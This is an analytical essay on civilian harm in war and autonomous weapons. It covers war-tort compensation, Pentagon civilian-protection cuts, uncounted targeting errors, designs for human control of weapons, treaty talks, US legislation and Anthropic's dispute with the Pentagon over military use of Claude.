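Victims may have a better chance of getting money from a state than of seeing anyone convicted. Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks international law must make reparation, and its victims don't have to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. The state is responsible for its armed forces' conduct even if a machine chose the target.

Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* explains that the law of state responsibility gives individual victims no right to compensation, so they usually depend on their government to press a claim. The law also covers only unlawful acts. If planners took all feasible precautions and still mistook a farmer's truck for a launcher, the attack may have been lawful, in which case the state would owe the farmer's family nothing. Victims can seldom sue in ordinary courts either. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) describes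 states' immunity from such claims as nearly complete and argues that the policy reasons for it are inadequate.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts" to fill the gap. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order payment without convicting anyone of a crime. Her 2016 proposal covered serious violations by autonomous weapons, and *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extends it to civilian harm in war generally. States would pay for harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. Prosecutors could still pursue war crimes, just as a drunk driver can face both a criminal trial and a lawsuit.

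The proposal fits the incentive problem well because it would raise h, the force's share of the loss. It would also make the argument over who pressed the button matter less to victims. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, argues for a lasting institution because special bodies, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, help only the victims of particular conflicts. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, also object that international law often doesn't require states to pay anything for the innocent civilians they kill.

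It would be hard to get states to accept liability without fault, since those that bomb most often would pay most. Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that such a rule would probably disrupt the present balance of interests in the laws of war. It could also change how both sides fight. An enemy could put rocket launchers beside houses to make each attack more expensive, and a rich state might come to treat the payments as the price of continuing its attacks. Payments would therefore have to supplement the duty to take precautions, since they can't replace the person a family has lost.

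States have sometimes paid large sums without admitting liability. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, the airliner that Vincennes shot down. The agreement came after years of litigation and averaged about $213,000 for each of the 290 people on board.

### Payments in practice

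American payments to civilians are normally voluntary. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* describes them as a way to express sympathy and support the mission, not as compensation or an admission of wrongdoing. Commanders decide on them case by case. According to CIVIC's *Reference Guide*, Congress authorised $3 million a year for these payments. Just Security compares this with a projected military budget of $849.8 billion. The authorised sum equals about $3.50 for every $1 million of that budget.

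The Pentagon often pays nothing. For 2022 it reported no civilian casualties and no payments, as Truthout's *The Pentagon Continues to Exonerate Itself of Harming Noncombatants* noted. For 2025 it accepted that three air strikes in Yemen had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. It decided payment was "not appropriate" in all three cases and gave no specific reason.

No reliable overall figure exists for how often the United States accepts claims. Thompson and colleagues call the number of acknowledged cases vanishingly small. The Pentagon's figures for 2025 are incomplete. US Africa Command finished assessing three reports of civilian harm and accepted one, while three more were still open. Central Command still had 15 incidents in Yemen to assess in February 2026. These numbers are too small to give an acceptance rate, and many families never file a report because they don't know how or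 don't know whose aircraft hit them.

Other countries have paid more readily, though not always in larger amounts. Thompson and colleagues report that Britain awarded £32 million in more than 6,600 cases from Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of less than £4,900. In 2026 the Netherlands disclosed that it had offered an apology and compensation for a Dutch air strike on a university building in Mosul a decade earlier.

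### Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. The plan included a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff, collect data and spread lessons from past mistakes. The center's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). That is a reduction of more than three-quarters, though the department describes it as roughly two-thirds.

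ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the cuts went well beyond the center, shrinking the whole programme from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Before the cuts, the programme cost an estimated $80 million a year, or about $5,900 for each of the 13,629 munitions that the head of Central Command counted in the war with Iran.

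Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the military's top commanders early in 2025 how far to cut the programme. According to ProPublica, nine chose the option that preserved the most staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The answers complicate the theory that a force will neglect harm to outsiders, because the commanders thought the staff helped them fight, and a political leader further from the fighting overruled them.

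The programme had problems before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the programme had fully met none of its 11 objectives by the planned date. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge took more than two years to decide which offices were responsible for which tasks. But the inspector general also found that the department had reversed some of its progress and might no longer comply with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. A former official from the center told The Intercept (2026) that even this report was a "whitewash".

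In July 2026 the center still had nine staff and could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike, according to officials cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In April the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, had proposed restoring the wider programme to 70 full-time staff and giving the center more influence by moving it from the Army to the Joint Staff. At the end of August, NPR (2026) described growing pressure for at least a partial restart, but the plan was still a proposal. In September the United States sent no delegation to an allied meeting on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had co-founded, according to Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026).

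The remaining staff have worked on correcting the information that targeting officers see. They helped add a layer of civilian data to the Maven targeting software and built an AI assistant. In an exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. The department published no accuracy figure for the faster work.

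### Mistakes that nobody counts

Without investigations, a force also lacks the figures it needs to decide whether a human check is worth keeping. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. If 300 of them were real and each involved one munition, about 2.2% of the munitions would have harmed civilians, compared with less than 0.01% if the case under investigation were the only real one. Even the higher figure would not be an error rate, because some victims may have been bystanders near lawful targets.

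Visiting strike sites can change the count of civilian deaths. The Pentagon interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites for its three Yemen cases because the area was contested. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, drew on visits to several strike sites and counted 208 civilians killed in the same campaign, 55 more than the Pentagon. The gap may shrink as the military reviews its open cases.

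Corrections can take years. In 2025, after a review prompted by information from outside groups, Africa Command accepted that its April 2018 strike near El Buur in Somalia had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged. An officer who judged the command's accuracy from its record in 2019 would have undercounted the deaths by one.

The standard for accepting a case can also distort casualty counts. The Pentagon counts civilian casualties only if they "more likely than not" occurred. If 100 reported incidents each have a 40% chance of being real, it will count none, although about 40 probably happened. If each has a 60% chance, it will count all 100. That standard may be reasonable for deciding whom to pay, but an analyst should add up the probabilities to estimate an error rate.

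A database of civilian harm was due to start operating on 1 October 2025, but the department ended its funding. To inform decisions about human judgement, such a database would need to record who or what identified the target, whether a person reviewed it, how long the review took and why the mistake happened. Without those details, a force might know how many civilians had died but not whether to retrain its reviewers or repair its software.

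Uneven investigation is especially misleading when a force compares two arrangements. Suppose it makes 5,000 strikes with a human check near the front and 5,000 with autonomous weapons deep in enemy territory, and each group includes 100 wrongful strikes. If investigators discover half of the mistakes near the front but only a tenth of those deep in enemy territory, the force will know of 50 wrongful strikes with the check and 10 without it. The autonomous weapons will look five times as safe, and commanders may remove the check because most of the distant mistakes were never discovered.

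## Where rules place the human, and whom each rule protects

A force with poor records of its mistakes still has to decide where to put human judgement. It can require a person to check every target, require no checks, or choose one of several arrangements in between. Each choice leaves different people exposed to the remaining errors.

### Five designs

| Design | What the person knows when deciding | Errors the person can still stop | Who carries most of the remaining risk |
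|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every strike | The current picture of one target, and the software's label | A wrong label, or harm to bystanders who have just arrived | Soldiers and the people they defend, because of the delay |
| Supervision with a veto | What the weapon is about to attack, often only seconds beforehand | Mistakes the person notices in time, and repeats of the same mistake | Anyone the weapon misidentifies |
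| Limits set before launch | What is usually in the area, but not what will be there | Mistakes that planners can foresee | Civilians who enter the area or resemble the target type |
| Different rules for different surroundings | What kind of place the weapon is in | Those that the local rule leaves time to stop | People in places the force has classified wrongly |
| Ban on autonomous attacks against people | For attacks on people, whatever the soldier or pilot can see | Software mistaking a civilian for a fighter | Soldiers who have to fight without the weapon, and people inside vehicles it may attack |

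Requiring approval and allowing a veto lead to opposite errors when the reviewer runs out of time. Suppose software flags 100 objects, of which 80 are real threats and 20 are harmless. A reviewer who always decides correctly needs 5 to 25 seconds per object but has only 10, so they finish in time for about a quarter of them. If the weapon needs approval to fire, it doesn't attack the rest, and the force misses about 60 threats. If it fires unless the reviewer stops it, it attacks the rest, including about 15 harmless objects. The reviewer is equally fast and accurate under both rules, so the choice of rule determines whether the errors endanger soldiers or civilians.

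Limits set before launch protect civilians better when they are tight. Suppose a harmless truck that the software would mistake for a rocket launcher drives into the area once every five hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/5)

which is 18% for an attack lasting one hour and about 3% for one lasting 10 minutes. But a real launcher that comes out of hiding after 11 minutes will escape.

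### Missiles approaching a ship

Approving each target separately does little good on a ship under missile attack. The operator sees a speed, a height and a course, and will know hardly more after ten seconds than after one. The crew bears nearly all the risk of the delay. An officer could instead approve a whole group at once, for example by confirming that eight fast, low objects on the radar are an attack and letting the weapon engage each one.

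Under a rule that gives the supervisor only a veto, the ship can fire immediately, so the supervisor will probably be too late to stop a first mistaken shot but may prevent a second. The remaining risk falls mainly on friendly pilots and airline passengers nearby.

Limits set beforehand can work very well here. Suppose a captain allows the weapon to attack only objects flying towards the ship below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. A weapon with these limits would not have fired at Flight 655, which was flying at nearly 4,000 metres and roughly 200 metres a second. It could still have fired at the Exocet missiles that hit USS Stark, because they skim the sea at around 300 metres a second, but not at the plane that launched them.

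These limits would also let through a missile that dives from high altitude. A captain would need separate limits for such missiles, and those would be harder to set. Patriot batteries shot down allied jets in 2003, one of them because the software misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

A navy could also vary the rule by location, with automatic fire on the open ocean and human approval near an airport. But someone could forget to change the setting. A ship that leaves a busy strait with human approval still required defends itself more slowly for no benefit, and one that enters the strait in automatic mode puts airliners at risk.

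A ban on autonomous attacks against people would not disadvantage the crew in this situation, because a missile carries no people. Crewed aircraft are harder to classify. If the ban covers any attack that is likely to kill a person, the weapon has to distinguish a fighter jet from a missile before it fires.

### Armed men in a crowded street

Suppose a drone crew hears of four armed men in a market street, not far from an army patrol. They might be fighters, off-duty police or men guarding a shop. An extra minute is far more useful here than at sea, because the crew can phone the local police or watch whether the men hide when the patrol comes into view. Meanwhile the patrol can take cover, which makes waiting less dangerous.

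Approval at the time of the strike also lets someone see who is standing nearby. Suppose that fighters would kill two soldiers if left alone, and that a strike would kill all four men and one bystander. Let p be the probability that the men are fighters. Leaving out the deaths of any fighters, a strike lowers expected deaths only if

2p > 4(1 − p) + 1

which means that p must be above 5/6, or about 83%. If a second bystander walks up, the condition becomes p > 1, so the strike would not lower expected deaths even if the men were certainly fighters. A reviewer looking at a live picture can call off the attack for that reason.

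A veto is much worse for the people in the market. The supervisor has only a few seconds, which is not enough time to phone the police, and the weapon fires if the supervisor is still unsure when the time runs out.

Limits set before launch can permit attacks on the wrong people. A commander who authorises attacks on "armed men in this street for the next two hours" has chosen a target type that includes police and shop guards. Shortening the period to 10 minutes would reduce the number of mistakes, but it wouldn't make the weapon any better at distinguishing guards from fighters.

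If the rule depends on the surroundings, using force in the market should require human approval, while using it in an empty field outside town might not. Fighters who learn where the boundary is have a reason to stay where approval is required, which puts both the patrol and the shoppers in more danger.

A ban on autonomous attacks against people leaves the decision to the patrol or a remote pilot. They can still get it wrong, as the soldiers in Kunar did when they attacked girls cutting grass. The ban also needs to cover vehicles. Otherwise, a weapon allowed to attack vehicles could kill the four men if they climb into a pickup, without anyone deciding whether they were fighters.

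### Geneva and the Red Cross proposal

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Their expert group's draft text calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, which comes closest to setting different rules for different surroundings. The group's May 2025 draft also listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

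The wording lets the same agreement cover a ship's gun and a drone over a market. However, it has the same weakness as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", since each government can decide what is appropriate. A government could apply it in good faith and still give the human only a veto over the drone's strikes.

Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, described the November conference as a chance to discuss a possible basis for a future agreement. On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to write them, but governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

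Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, describes the same night as a failure. More than 100 states had pressed for a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Just before 5 a.m., after an all-night session, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations. The Guardian stresses Russia's objections, whereas JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

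Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a consensus, so the rules will probably stay close to what the United States and Russia already accept. States that want stronger rules could negotiate them outside the convention, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

In its *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it suggests limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, restricting the duration, area and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

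The ICRC's proposal therefore combines several of the five designs. A ship could still defend itself automatically against missiles on the open sea, but an autonomous weapon could not attack the men in the market. The hardest case for the proposal is a night attack by enemy infantry on a trench with no civilians for miles around. The attackers are lawful targets unless they are wounded or surrendering, but the ban would stop the defenders from using an autonomous weapon against them. It would protect attackers whom the software might fail to recognise as surrendering, and the defenders would face more risk as a result.

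### What the United States and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

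Bessent's version rules out very little, even if both governments keep to it. A commander who sets an area and a time limit before launch is involved in the decision, and so is a supervisor with a three-second veto. The statements may be more useful as a starting point for discussion, since military officials could now ask each other what "involved" means for a particular weapon.

### The Senate's draft defence bill

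In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added more detailed rules to its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Arms Control Today reports that autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The planned incident database would include near misses as well as failures.

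The rules have some support in both parties. They largely follow a bill from two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Senator Mark Kelly with a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Senator Adam Schiff's separate *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons too. But the committee's draft is not meant to stop autonomous weapons, since it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

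The effect of the requirement for intervention depends largely on how the Pentagon would read it. A Ukrainian-style drone that finishes its attack after jamming cuts the link can't obey a late order to turn away. If every weapon had to remain stoppable until impact, such a drone would have to abort when it lost the link, and the target would often escape. If weapons only had to accept orders while the link worked, the drone could continue, but nobody could call it off if a family walked into its path. The records could help only after the strike, when investigators could use them to find out why the weapon chose the target and prevent another mistake.

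The draft's one absolute rule forbids using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Another senator had proposed forbidding the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft doesn't forbid that.

The Senate's rules are not yet law. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final bill. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December. The section headings in the procurement and research parts of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* do not mention human judgement, though such rules could be in another part. One heading covers the availability of the testing office's annual reports, which the Pentagon had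 decided to stop publishing.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use far more drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would permit a similar one, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

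The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons while "winning the cost exchange". It doesn't mention human judgement, though the command would still have to follow the department's directive.

Human approval can be practical even with large numbers of weapons. Reviewing 10,000 targets a day for one minute each takes about 167 hours, which 14 people could cover by working one 12-hour shift each if the targets arrived evenly. But if all 10,000 appeared within the same ten minutes, reviewing them in that time would take 1,000 people. A command that expects mass attacks will therefore be tempted by designs in which the person decides earlier or only supervises.

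### A limit set by a supplier

A company can also restrict how a military uses its software. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude model for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes its timeline of the dispute over these terms from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept it, and the company refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

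Anthropic's argument is partly about error rates. *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a federal judge's decision from March, opens with the company's view that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. A supplier may well know its model's faults better than a buyer does, but it knows much less about a particular battle, including what will happen to the soldiers if they can't use the model.

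The Pentagon's main argument is about missed threats. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations, and the court's majority took seriously the risk of a model shutting down unexpectedly during one. A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon's side, since voters can remove a government that sets bad rules for war but not a company's board.

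A restriction that both sides know in advance is less dangerous than a sudden shutdown, because commanders can plan around it. But they can do so only if they know what it covers, and people disagree about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon. For example, a drone that attacks a target after losing its link to its operator might or might not count.

The restriction also protects civilians only from uses of Claude. If the Pentagon puts another company's model in the same weapon, the danger to a family near the target depends on that model's accuracy. Anthropic can change its terms, and had already loosened them for national security work.

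The courts have so far reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products, and an order barring military contractors from doing business with the company. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and called the record behind the government's actions "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

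On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

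### Whether an enemy without rules makes them unaffordable

A common argument against all these rules is that an enemy without them will fire first and win. How much truth there is in this depends on how fast the fighting is. Suppose two drone crews are hunting each other, and each takes m seconds on average to find the other and fire. If the times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) and one crew needs an extra d seconds for a human check, its chance of firing first is

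½e^(−d/m)

Without the check, the chance is one half. If the hunt takes five minutes on average, a 10-second check lowers the chance only to 48%. If the hunt takes 15 seconds, the same check lowers it to 26%, and few crews would survive long at those odds. The argument is therefore strong for close defence and weak for most attacks on artillery or supply trucks.

A check can even help a force that is short of weapons. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, the careful reviewer raised the share of strikes that hit real threats from 68% to 86%. A force with 100 drones and plenty of targets would therefore destroy about 86 real threats with that reviewer and 68 without, as long as the delay didn't let many of them escape. An enemy with ten times as many drones would still destroy more targets.

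Even if an enemy gains by dropping its human check, a country should drop its own only if doing so would reduce its losses. Suppose the country loses 100 people a month when both sides use a check and 150 when only the enemy drops it. If dropping its own check would reduce the losses to 130, the country would save 20 people a month. But if its weapons then hit its own troops and provoked more attacks, the losses could rise to 160, and it should keep the check.

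These figures leave out foreign civilians. If dropping the check saves 20 of the country's own people but kills 40 more civilians across the border, keeping it does more harm than good only if those civilians count for less than half as much as the country's own people. The law also limits this argument, because an enemy's violations don't release a country from its duties towards civilians. The country may drop a human check that the law doesn't require, but it must still verify its targets.

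In the version where both sides end up losing 130 people instead of 100, both would gain from an agreement to keep the human check. Such an agreement is difficult to verify because a drone that needs approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

The argument from competition has some historical support. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, largely because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. A mine of this kind is a very simple autonomous weapon that attacks people, so a ban on more advanced ones could come under the same pressure.

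Ukraine, however, has mostly kept people in charge of choosing targets, even though it is short of soldiers and is fighting a country that opposes binding rules.

A ban on autonomous attacks against people would do little to weaken Ukraine's defence against Russian missiles and drones. It would do more to weaken its defence against infantry creeping towards a thinly held trench at night, when the few defenders might be asleep or wounded.
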